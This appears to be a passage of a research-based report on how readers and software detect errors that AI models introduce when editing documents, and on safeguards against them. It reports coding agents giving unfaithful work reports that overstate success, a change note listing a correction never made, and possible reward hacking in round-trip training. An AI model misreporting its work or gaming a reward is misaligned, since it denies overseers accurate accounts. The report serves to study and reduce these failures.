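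A reviewer could save time by checking only the doubtful parts, but only if the deliverable shows which parts those are. *The Checking Problem* (2026), an analysis of AI tools for regulated firms, found that when a tool gave no sign of its confidence, reviewers had to check all of its output. When the tool cited its sources and stated its confidence, they could keep errors within the chosen limit by checking 49% of the output in 17 of the 20 configurations tested. A split ledger normally has neither citations nor confidence ratings.

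Some recipients couldn't judge the result even if they had the time. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* points out that a person who lacks the background for legal or technical text may not know what a good version looks like or recognise a failure. Expert reviewers may also resign, and Tate and Yang (2026) warn in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* that their junior replacements may be readier to trust the AI's text and approve it quickly.

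### Checking some of the figures

Checking a sample takes less time than checking everything, but it can easily miss an error. Suppose a report contains 200 figures, the model has altered one of them, and the recipient compares 20 randomly chosen figures with the source. The chance that the altered figure is among them is 20/200, or 10%.

If the model has altered five figures, the check misses them all only if all five are among the 180 that the recipient didn't look at. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

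1 − (180 × 179 × 178 × 177 × 176) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) ≈ 0.41,

or about 41%. The same method gives the other values in this table:

| Altered figures, out of 200 | Chance that checking 20 finds at least one | Figures to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 190 |
| 5 | 41% | 90 |
| 20 | 89% | 27 |

Checking a sample of entries usually catches widespread damage but often misses a single wrong figure. In DELEGATE-52, most of the damage came from sudden failures that could cut a document's score by about half. If half the entries in a ledger were missing, a treasurer who looked for 20 of the original entries would almost certainly notice. But if the model recorded one $412 flight as $421, the treasurer would probably find 20 correct entries and trust the rest.

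The errors a spot check can reveal also depend on where the sample comes from. If the treasurer picks entries from the new files and looks them up in the old ledger, the check can't reveal an entry that the model dropped. Picking entries from the old ledger and looking for them in the new files can reveal a dropped entry, but not an invented one. Checking for both means sampling from both, which doubles the work.

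A treasurer who checks the largest amounts first, rather than choosing at random, will find the most expensive wrong amounts more often. This won't help with a small change to a condition, such as a deadline or an exception, because a condition's size doesn't show how important it is.

### Why a fluent error is harder to notice than a missing page

A reader can notice a missing page because the page numbers skip, a sentence breaks off, or the file is noticeably shorter. When a model gets a fact wrong while rewriting a page, the sentence is usually complete and fits its surroundings, so a reader who sees only the new version has no reason to question it. Stronger models delete less, so their errors leave fewer of these signs.

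Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of how people deal with false answers from AI systems. They point out that right and wrong answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent, so readers depend on a visible cue, such as an inconsistency or a source, to become suspicious. They treat suspicion, checking and the decision to rely on the answer as separate, because a person can suspect an error without looking for it, or look and not find it.

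*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes an extreme case from a personal assistant built on language models. A fault in one program filled a file with error messages instead of notes for a daily digest. The model that wrote the digest turned the error messages into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the assistant sent it out as usual. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible". An empty digest would have shown the user that something had broken, but this one looked normal.

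Missing text can be just as hard to notice if the rest of the document reads smoothly without it. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. Together the reviewers caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. A human reader of the finished text would face the same difficulty, because nothing on the page is wrong. The spending report missing from the youth club's summary is one such omission.

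### How often people check, and what prompts them

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States. They collected the answers in May 2025, when fewer people used these tools. Respondents described in their own words whether they checked AI results, and why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, and 24% rarely or never. Only 13% wrote that they always checked.

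Some people said they didn't check because they used AI only for things that didn't matter to them. Others said they stopped checking because the results were usually right. One person wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

About 11% of respondents said they checked a result when it looked suspicious or contradicted something they knew. Kelley and colleagues note that people may therefore skip the check when the only errors are hard to spot. The most common method, which a quarter mentioned, was to compare the result with other sources, often through a web search. That can expose a false statement about the world, but not a change the model made to the treasurer's ledger, because no website lists the original entries.

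Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. This is compatible with the answers above, because someone who checks important reports and skips routine ones belongs in both groups. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and people may claim to check more than they do. Neither survey measures how many errors the checks find.

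### Judging answers with an AI's help

Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Measuring it requires tasks with known answers and a record of what people decide. The largest recent study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The questions included whether an AI was being deceptive, whether its plan of action was safe, and which factual answers were right. None involved comparing an edited document with its source.

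At least three people answered each question under each of three conditions, and the researchers used the most common answer. In one condition, people worked alone. In another, a Claude Sonnet model suggested up to three answers in random order with a short reason for each. In the third, a Gemini model split the question into parts and filled in most of them for the person to review.

Without help, people's answers were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. With Sonnet's suggestions, this fell to 20.6%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also did better on the questions that Sonnet got right. For every 1,000 questions, the published rates work out like this:

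| | Number of questions | People right, alone | People right, with Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet wrong | 347 | 127 | 71 |
| Sonnet right | 653 | 498 | 546 |
| All | 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

The suggestions removed 56 of the 127 cases in which a person could have corrected the model, but a manager who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that they made little difference. Gemini's help had a similar effect. It raised overall accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%, but lowered accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions that Gemini got wrong.

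Offering several answers seldom helped people notice when the first was wrong, although that was its purpose. On the questions about lying, when the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong and another suggestion was right, only 11% of the people who chose a suggestion chose the right one. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet ranked first, so they weren't simply following its ranking, and the wrong answer may have been more convincing.

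These figures don't quite measure how often people catch errors. People who worked alone never saw Sonnet's answer, so the 36.7% is how often they were right where Sonnet was wrong, not how often they saw a wrong answer and rejected it. Shi and colleagues also ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The Sonnet model that made the suggestions couldn't search the web, while the one that set the standard could on two of the eight question sets. On one of those two, which tested facts, the suggestions lowered accuracy by 26.3 points, perhaps partly because the suggestions were worse.

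An earlier experiment by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a milder effect. People saw the two likeliest answers from GPT-5-mini on questions where the model was least sure of itself, and their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were correct and 5.3 points where the model was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. So people didn't get worse at correcting the model, but they didn't clearly get better either. Both studies found that help from an AI mainly passes on its right answers. The evidence that it also makes people miss more of the wrong ones is weaker.

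### Source passages or an explanation?

An experiment from March 2026 comes closer to checking a document. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, gave 162 people tables of facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. Each table had five entries, such as the location of a study and its main finding. The researchers had replaced 30% of the entries with plausible but wrong ones. Participants had to mark each entry as correct or incorrect, using one of three aids to which the researchers had assigned them at random:

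- the full article as a PDF
- the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the entry, selected by a search program
- an explanation of the entry by a language model.

The study gives overall accuracy and the share of entries that people accepted. Because 30% of the entries were wrong, these two numbers also determine how many of the wrong entries people caught. If c is that share, then

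accuracy − acceptance = 0.6c − 0.3.

For the group with explanations, accuracy was 80.8% and acceptance 86.5%, which makes c about 0.40. The last two columns of this table come from the same calculation:

| Aid | Seconds per entry | Overall accuracy | Wrong entries caught | Right entries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 74% | 91% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 81% | 84% |
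| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 40% | 98% |

The explanations saved the most time, but people who used them missed about six in ten wrong entries. The differences in overall accuracy were too small to rule out chance, and the groups were about equally confident in their judgements. Someone who judged the aids by speed, confidence and overall accuracy would probably choose the explanations, because their drawback appears only when the results for wrong entries are examined separately.

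The passages did well because they helped people find the evidence but left the decision to them. They also made people reject more correct entries, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm an entry. For entries that combined several facts, such as a list of threats to a species, people who had the whole article were the most accurate, although their lead over the group with passages could be due to chance.

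Irons and colleagues put the explanations at an unfair disadvantage by instructing the model to justify each entry, right or wrong, while telling participants that a different AI would check the entry and explain whether it was correct. An honest checker might have done better, and the model sometimes did point out that an entry was wrong. The result applies best to a model defending its own work, which is what a recipient gets after asking it, "Are you sure this is right?" Blanchard and colleagues found the same pattern in other studies, where explanations could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

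Office workers may do worse than 74%. The participants knew they were looking for errors, the articles were short, and the researchers excluded people who hadn't opened the source. But the participants were members of the public with no stake in the data, and a professional might take more care. If the recipient of the report with 200 figures checked 20 of them against the source, the check would have a 10% chance of including a single altered figure. If the recipient recognised an altered figure 74% of the time, the chance of finding it would fall to about 7%.

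### The model's own account of its work

The quickest thing to check is the model's message. If it lists the model's changes and any problems, the recipient can go straight to those places. This works only if the message is accurate.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied such messages in real conversations between software developers and coding agents. They started with 1,221 passages that other researchers had labelled as inaccurate accounts of an agent's work. They kept only cases where the user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error, which left 395 claims.

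An agent's admission doesn't prove that the claim was wrong, since a model may back down when a user objects. The researchers therefore compared each claim with the records of what the agent had done, such as its commands, its edits and the results of its tests. The records couldn't settle 56 of the claims. Two of the researchers independently sorted the other 339, with good agreement:

| Type of unfaithful claim | Share | Example |
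|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", when two of the controls on the page still had the old design |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | A count of 14 open tasks, when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | A guess about why an app was silent, stated as the established cause |
| Evidence from the wrong place | 8.3% | A new fix declared "healthy" on the basis of a check of the previous version |

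The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one type. The largest group contains 110 claims that a job was complete when a required part was missing or wrong. In a document task, this would be under-editing with a message that hides it. GLM 5.2's change note in the financial review had the same effect, because it listed a correction that was never made in the schedule.

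The 69.3% is a share of unfaithful claims, not of messages. To find out how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of conversations and took one message from each. Of the 435 messages that reported on work, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The annotators counted a claim as unfaithful only if they had evidence against it or could identify a specific point on which it went beyond the records. It wasn't enough that the agent hadn't tested the claim.

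Much of what these messages said was true, which makes the false parts harder to find. One agent merged two versions of a program, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, which the tests didn't check, so the developer's request was still open.

The table covers only errors that users noticed, so the true mix may be different. Developers can run the program and see it fail, which probably makes overstated success easier to notice than, say, a wrong explanation. Resolving a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time, though half of the cases took less than 6 minutes. Neither figure includes the time the user spent reading.

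Nobody seems to have made a similar count for messages about edited documents. A treasurer can't test a ledger by running it, and so has one less way to catch an unfaithful message.

### Errors that reached a court or a client

Court filings are the best public record of errors that the person responsible missed, because the other side has a reason to look for mistakes and the judge's decision is public. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which someone relied on false material from an AI. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill. Scientific American reported that the number of new decisions had levelled off at around 350 to 400 a quarter.

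Many of these cases involve references that a model invented, which is a different problem from changing a real source. Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* counts the two separately. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* from 2023, lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and had to pay $5,000. The database lists 10 invented decisions, 1 false quotation and 7 misrepresentations of case law in that case.

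Some cases involve only altered sources. In November 2025, a Vermont court considered a lawyer's filing in which the only listed fault was a false quotation from case law. That month, a New York court publicly censured a lawyer who had misrepresented three decisions. Charlotin lists no invented decision in either case.

*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a May 2026 case in which a law clerk found invented quotations in the first draft of a brief. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it, believing it was accurate. It contained seven quotations that weren't in the cited decisions or that misrepresented them. The court fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI. The edit had either left old errors in place or added new ones, and comparing the quotations with the decisions would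 have revealed either kind.

Invented decisions are the most common type of error in the database, ahead of misrepresented decisions and false quotations, according to Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026). But altered quotations probably go unnoticed more often, because someone has to open the real decision and find the passage to discover them, while a search is enough to show that an invented decision doesn't exist. The ranking therefore doesn't show that models invent sources more often than they alter them.

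Outside the courts, errors usually become public only when the client is a public body. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte Australia apologised for AI-generated errors in an A$440,000 report for the Australian government, as Lockey and Gillespie recount. A private client might not find such errors, and would have little reason to announce them if it did.

### When people do catch errors

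Experts who have the sources and enough time find errors. In the GDPval study, graders who worked in the relevant occupation had to explain why they preferred one deliverable to another. They noticed when models ignored the reference files, invented data, miscalculated, or promised a file and didn't deliver it. But they were paid to compare deliverables and took over an hour on each comparison. Nobody had planted errors in the files, so the study doesn't show what share of errors the experts missed. Two experts agreed on which deliverable was better only 71% of the time.

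Specialists can also catch small errors that other readers would miss. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), doctors commented on summaries of research in their own field, some written by people and some by a model. In one summary, they noticed that "inhalation of 100%" lacked the word "oxygen". They also found errors in the model's summaries, such as a text that wrongly described itself as a systematic review. However, some doctors listed a lack of mistakes as typical of the summaries they thought an AI had written. A doctor who expects this might read such a summary less critically.

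The strongest evidence in favour of human readers comes from the assistant that reported the imaginary platform crisis. Over eight weeks in the spring of 2026, Wu, who built and ran it, documented 22 failures that had set off no useful alarm. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks, which reported no problem during most of the failures. A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the failures. Wu then set aside 30 minutes a week to read what the assistant had sent, and this reading continued to find more than the automated checks did.

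The comparison favours the reader, because a failure that the tests caught at once wouldn't have counted as silent. It also leaves out any failure that nobody had found by the end of the study. The study covered one system with one user, who knew that system better than most recipients know the model that edits their files.

Wu's examples also show that readers are good at noticing visible gaps and changes in quality. Some failures were discovered after a reader remarked "this digest looks shallow" or mentioned that the previous day's analysis hadn't arrived. Someone who reads the same kind of report every day can recognise such problems without opening a source. But one weekly review filled up with leftover headings in place of findings and still looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks. The silent failures as a whole went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, so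 anyone who acted on the output in the meantime would have learned of the error too late.

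## Ways to reduce or reveal alterations, and how well they work

Readers miss many alterations, so it helps to prevent some and have software flag others. The easiest safeguard is to tell the model to keep the original text, but in the study of code repairs, about two-thirds of the excess editing remained. Other safeguards limit what a model can change, or check its work against the source.

### Tools in DELEGATE-52

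A basic harness with tools lowered the final scores of the four OpenAI models that Laban and colleagues tested by about 6 points on average. The loss varied between models:

| Model | After 2 edits, without / with tools | After 20 edits, without / with tools | Edits made only with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 / 89.2 | 71.5 / 68.3 | 45% |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7 / 90.7 | 66.1 / 63.4 | 39% |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8 / 83.2 | 60.5 / 52.1 | 15% |
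| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 / 84.4 | 49.5 / 40.4 | 10% |

Laban and colleagues give two reasons. The models made about 8 to 12 tool calls per task, which gave them more text to process, and they mostly wrote the files out themselves anyway.

The second reason fits the table. The two models that used code most lost about 3 points by using tools, and the two that used it least lost 8 or 9. But the two that used code most were also the best overall, and four models aren't enough to tell whether code use or general ability explains their smaller losses.

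Tools may have lowered GPT 5.4's score by more than 3 points. Without tools, the model received every distractor file, but with tools it opened only 16% of them. Removing the distractors raised its score without tools to 77.8, so seeing fewer of them gave the model an advantage when it had tools, but it still scored lower. Most of the harm from tools came in the first round trip, after which the model scored 5 points lower with tools than without. From then on, it kept about three-quarters of its score in both conditions.

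### Would a better harness have helped?

In a May 2026 follow-up note, Microsoft Research stressed that this harness was simplified, not production-grade, and said that production systems can reduce the losses through verification loops, field-specific tools and orchestration (software that divides a job among several steps or agents). The objection is reasonable, but the note contains no experiment to support it. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of DELEGATE-52 with a stronger harness.

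Indirect evidence suggests that the harness can matter a great deal. GLM 5.3 scored 30.62 in Claude Code and 6.88 in OpenCode on the same set of office tasks. A poor result in a basic harness therefore doesn't show how the same model would do in a good one.

However, more developed systems also do worse on more complicated jobs. All eight agent systems that Park and colleagues tested on Word documents scored lower on combined edits than on single ones, by between 3 points (Claude Code) and 19 points (Qwen Code). The three people tested scored 16 points lower. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of 210 document tasks, found that scores fell substantially across models and harnesses when a task had more steps that depended on each other or required the agent to preserve the file's structure. Neither test edits the same document repeatedly, so neither measures how damage builds up.

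Orchestration can also introduce errors. In Sun and colleagues' handoff experiments, an authorisation check stopped nearly all forbidden actions but left the weakened conditions in the notes. A direct test of Microsoft's claim would run the same model through the same relays in both a basic and a production harness.

### Limiting what an edit can change

A harness can block changes outside the passage that needs editing. *PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that does this for research papers drafted by AI. The system numbers the lines, lets the model replace one passage of up to 40 lines, and keeps everything else unchanged. A program then checks that the paper still typesets without errors, that its citations are in the bibliography, and that its numbers are in the log of experiments. If a check fails, the system restores the last good version.

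In the main comparison, Yang scripted both PatchWrite's repairs and the repairs that rewrote a whole section. The script for rewriting always changed an unrelated sentence about a model's 12 layers to say 16, while all 192 of PatchWrite's repairs left that sentence unchanged. The result shows that the mechanism works as designed, but it doesn't measure how often a model would make such a change.

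Yang also had a real model, Qwen3.7-plus, propose the edits. The system accepted 144 of 192. The sentence about layers was lost in 8 of those, presumably because the model had included it in the block it replaced. In the 48 rejected attempts, the model nearly always tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the system didn't allow. One extra line in the prompt solved this, but the share of accepted edits that passed the test of whether the fault was fixed fell from 93.75% to 84.9%. When PatchWrite rejects an edit in normal use, it rewrites the whole section instead, so that edit loses the protection.

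*RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) limits each edit with a written permission called a contract. Before the edit, a model turns the user's request into a list of which files and how many lines may change, and which text must remain. The contract also records the version of the document, so that the edit can't overwrite changes a colleague has made in the meantime. A program enforces the contract when the system saves the file.

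The largest test used three small models and 30 editing tasks in LaTeX, a typesetting format. The researchers planted faults between the model's edit and the final save, for example by altering protected text. The table includes a comparison with Git, a tool programmers use to merge versions of a file.

| How the edit was saved | Tasks completed | Planted faults in the saved files |
|---|---|---|
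| Replacing the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Targeted edit without checks | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Targeted edit tied to the file's content | 57 of 180 | 120 |
| Git merge | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Contract | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

The contracts blocked every planted fault. Git reported no conflict in any of its 176 merges, so a merge without conflicts doesn't prove that the text is intact. Git did succeed in all 36 cases where the only difficulty was a newer version or a colleague's edit elsewhere in the file.

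Targeted edits had low completion rates mostly because of the planted faults. With Git, the completed tasks and the faults add up to 176, the number of attempts that reached a merge. Without planted faults, targeted edits would fail much less often.

A contract also doesn't guarantee that the model does the job. In a later test, a model was told to change the heading "What is Deep Learning?" but instead changed the same words in a comment that doesn't appear in the finished paper. The edit stayed within the contract, so the program accepted it.

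In a smaller test, writing and reviewing the contracts added about 15% to the cost of the edits themselves. The larger drawback may be that the software refuses good work. *Agent Mesh* (2026), a paper on a system that restricts coding agents, calls this the characteristic failure of such software. In one incident, an agent took 107 turns without getting any change accepted.

### Finding the other passages an edit affects

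Confining an edit to one passage doesn't help when a correction has to reach other passages too. *LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this problem. The system divides a document into parts, such as paragraphs and figures, and records when one part cites another, depends on it for a definition, contains it or deals with a similar topic.

When a user asks for an edit, the system finds the part to change and the parts connected to it. It gives the model only those parts, starting with direct citations, and normally stops at about 1,500 tokens. After the edit, it checks for broken references and for terms changed in one place but not others.

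Wang and colleagues tested LEDGER with six models on 1,900 cases. Its consistency score averaged 76.5%, compared with 56.6% when the models received the whole document. Programs calculated the score by checking references, terminology and section numbering. LEDGER has an advantage because its own check looks for some of the same faults, but it still scored 71.1% without that check. It scored 62.5% without the record of connections, so the record contributes more to the improvement than the check does.

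The system did worst when it had to move or renumber sections, scoring 54% for consistency. These edits change many of the connections at once, and Wang and colleagues say that a major reorganisation may require a completely new record.

LEDGER used about 16% fewer tokens per edit than giving the model the whole document. For very long documents, though, building the record of connections can take a while, and a mistake in it may hide a passage that needs changing. The consistency score also doesn't cover everything that faithfulness requires. A paragraph could have valid references and consistent terms but the wrong payment date.

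### Comparing the old and new versions

A diff is a list of the differences between two versions of a file. Suppose a treasurer asks a model to correct one payee in a ledger of 200 entries. The diff should contain one changed entry, and if it contains three, the treasurer needs to check only the other two. Tracked changes in Word serve the same purpose, but only if the editing software records every change. Comparing the saved files doesn't depend on that record.

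Asking the model for minimal changes makes a diff more useful, because a short diff is easier to read. In one repair that needed a single line changed, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines of code and added 60. A harmful change could easily go unnoticed in a diff that long.

A diff helps much less after a large restructuring. If the model splits the ledger into separate files by category, an ordinary diff lists all 200 entries as deletions from the old file and again as additions to the new ones. If a $412 flight has become $421, the treasurer has to match each deleted entry with an added one to find the error, which is the same work as checking without a diff. Converting the ledger to euros causes a similar problem even if no entries move, because every amount changes.

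A program can solve this for the split by comparing entries instead of lines. It reads all the entries from the old ledger and the new files, puts both lists in the same order and reports any entry without an exact match. The altered flight is then the only difference. For the euro conversion, the program can calculate what each amount should be. This doesn't work for a report that the model has rewritten in a new style, because no program can calculate what each new sentence should be.

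### Totals, counts and exact quotations

A deterministic check applies a fixed rule and always gives the same result for the same files. One example is adding up the amounts in a ledger, which takes very little computation. But different errors can leave the same total. A small ledger might list a $412 flight, a $260 hotel bill and a $180 printer, for a total of $852.

| Error after the split | Total | Number of entries | Found by comparing date, payee and amount |
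|---|---|---|---|
| The flight is missing | $440 | 2 | Yes |
| The flight costs $421 | $861 | 3 | Yes |
| The flight and hotel have swapped amounts | $852 | 3 | Yes |
| The hotel bill has the wrong date | $852 | 3 | Yes |
| A $180 taxi has replaced the printer | $852 | 3 | Yes |
| The printer is in the "Events" file | $852 | 3 | No |

Checking the total reveals only the first two errors. Counting the entries reveals only the missing flight, which the total already reveals. Comparing whole entries reveals every error except the misplaced printer, and it would reveal that too if the ledger listed each entry's category and the program compared it.

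When amounts are converted to euros, rounding can change each entry by up to half a cent, so the total of 200 entries can be off by up to €1 even when every entry is right. A check of the total that allows for this difference can miss an error of 60 cents. Recalculating each entry avoids the problem.

Like a total, PatchWrite's check on numbers can miss a swap. One of its test papers says, "Accuracy was 91.4 compared with the baseline 68.2". Swapping the two numbers would make the better method appear worse, but a rule that only looks for each number in the log of experiments would accept the false sentence, because both numbers are there. To catch the error, the check has to compare each number with the measurement it belongs to.

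Programs can also search a source for the exact words of a quotation. *Delegent* (2026) describes a harness in which helper agents search documents and return quoted evidence with their answers, and the software checks each quotation against its source. This check would have caught the "telepathic squirrel" in the audit study and the invented quotations in the court brief that Claude edited. It may also flag a genuine quotation because of a line break or a different apostrophe, so it needs to tolerate small differences like these.

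An accurate quotation can still mislead. The youth club's grant letter contains the words "It will pay $20,000 on May 1 and $20,000 on September 1". A summary that quotes only those words would pass a check of quotations against the source, but it would omit the condition on the second payment, which is in the letter's next sentence.

### Recording where each statement came from

A provenance record links each part of the finished work to its source. For the ledger, the model could label every entry in the new files with its original entry number. If the numbers run from 1 to 200, a program can check that each one appears exactly once, which reveals missing entries, duplicates, and invented entries that have no number. A model can copy the number correctly and still get the amount wrong, so the program should also compare each entry with its original.

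Saboia Moreira and Sweet (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, describe such records in a system of notes that people and agents maintain together. Every log entry lists the person responsible and the agent that wrote it. A checklist requires that numbers come from a program's output, not from an estimate.

The notes for a two-author project listed all 20 answers in each of two experiments as based on evidence. A later audit found that only 14 were in one experiment and 12 in the other. After a fix, 18 were in each. The original claims stayed in the notes alongside the corrections, so later readers could see what had gone wrong.

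This is a single private project, and the record didn't prevent the false claims. Somebody still had to go back and check. But a record can make checking quicker, because the checker doesn't have to search for the evidence first. If a report has 200 figures, a reference to the source row for each one could save the recipient hours, as long as the references are correct.

### Using a second model as a checker

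Many harnesses use a second model to review the first one's work. The second model can detect errors of meaning that no fixed rule covers, such as a dropped condition, but it may also flag correct text.

Suppose a checker reviews a ledger of 200 entries, one of which is wrong. It catches wrong entries 90% of the time and flags correct ones only 2% of the time. On average it will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 199 × 0.02 ≈ 4 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in five will be right. (The rates are invented.)

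False alarms only waste time if a person looks into each alarm, but they can damage the document if the system sends them straight back to the first model. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) finds that agents damage correct work when someone falsely accuses them of a mistake. A harness should therefore require evidence for an alarm, such as the original entry, before it lets a model change anything.

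Using a second model also helps less if both models tend to miss the same errors. If each misses 20% of errors, together they miss 4% when their misses are independent, but still 20% when they miss the same ones. Litvak ran 10 papers with planted errors through several AI reviewers, and the seven errors that every reviewer missed were all deletions. The monitor that Kaynar and colleagues tested also did little about truncated tables, which look complete to anyone who hasn't seen the rest.

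Experiments have found that having a second model review the work brings little or no benefit. In the main RevGuard test, a second model revised 42 of 48 contracts. Its changes made the permissions in seven contracts match the ones the researchers had written, and made none worse. But the models completed 46 of 48 tasks with or without the review, and in the larger test they completed slightly fewer with it. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) tested agents on matching passages of classical texts with their translations. Adding an audit to an agent's work raised the score by 0.03 points, which could easily be chance.

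*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that agents asked to review coding work "barely tell right from wrong". They may do better on a narrower task, such as comparing one claim with one page, where the EverydayBench judge agreed fairly well with people.

### Training models on round trips

Developers could also train models to preserve documents. Laban and colleagues suggest using the 52 domains of DELEGATE-52 for reinforcement learning. The model would edit a document, then undo the edit, and receive a reward for restoring the original.

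The obvious reward is the similarity between the original document s and the rebuilt one ŝ:

R = sim(s, ŝ).

A model that ignores both instructions returns s unchanged and gets the maximum reward of 1. A model that makes a difficult edit and loses 2% of the content gets 0.98. Training would therefore push models towards doing nothing. To prevent this, Laban and colleagues recommend also rewarding the model for following the instruction. They don't give a formula, but a simple one would be

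R = F × sim(s, ŝ),

where F is the share of the instruction that the edited document satisfies. Returning the document unchanged now gives F = 0 and no reward.

They also mention that the model could cheat by adding a copy of the original to the edited file, then using the copy to restore the document. F might still be 1 unless the grader also penalises leftover text. To measure F, someone has to check the edited document, which the round trip was supposed to avoid. And if the model misreads 03/04 as 3 April in both directions, it restores the ledger perfectly, so the training could reinforce the misreading.

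Rewards for good writing can have similar side effects. *RLDE* (2026) trains an editing system with rewards for readability, fluency and grammar, and warns that such a system may learn to delete text because shorter passages are more readable. It relies on human ratings of whether the edits preserve meaning to show that an improvement is real.

Laban and colleagues propose training on round trips but don't test it. In the closest experiment, by Zhu and colleagues, a penalty for unnecessary edits cut a small model's excess editing from 0.189 to 0.050. They had planted the bugs themselves in short functions, so they knew how small each repair could be. Nobody knows the smallest edit needed to split a ledger or update a staff handbook.
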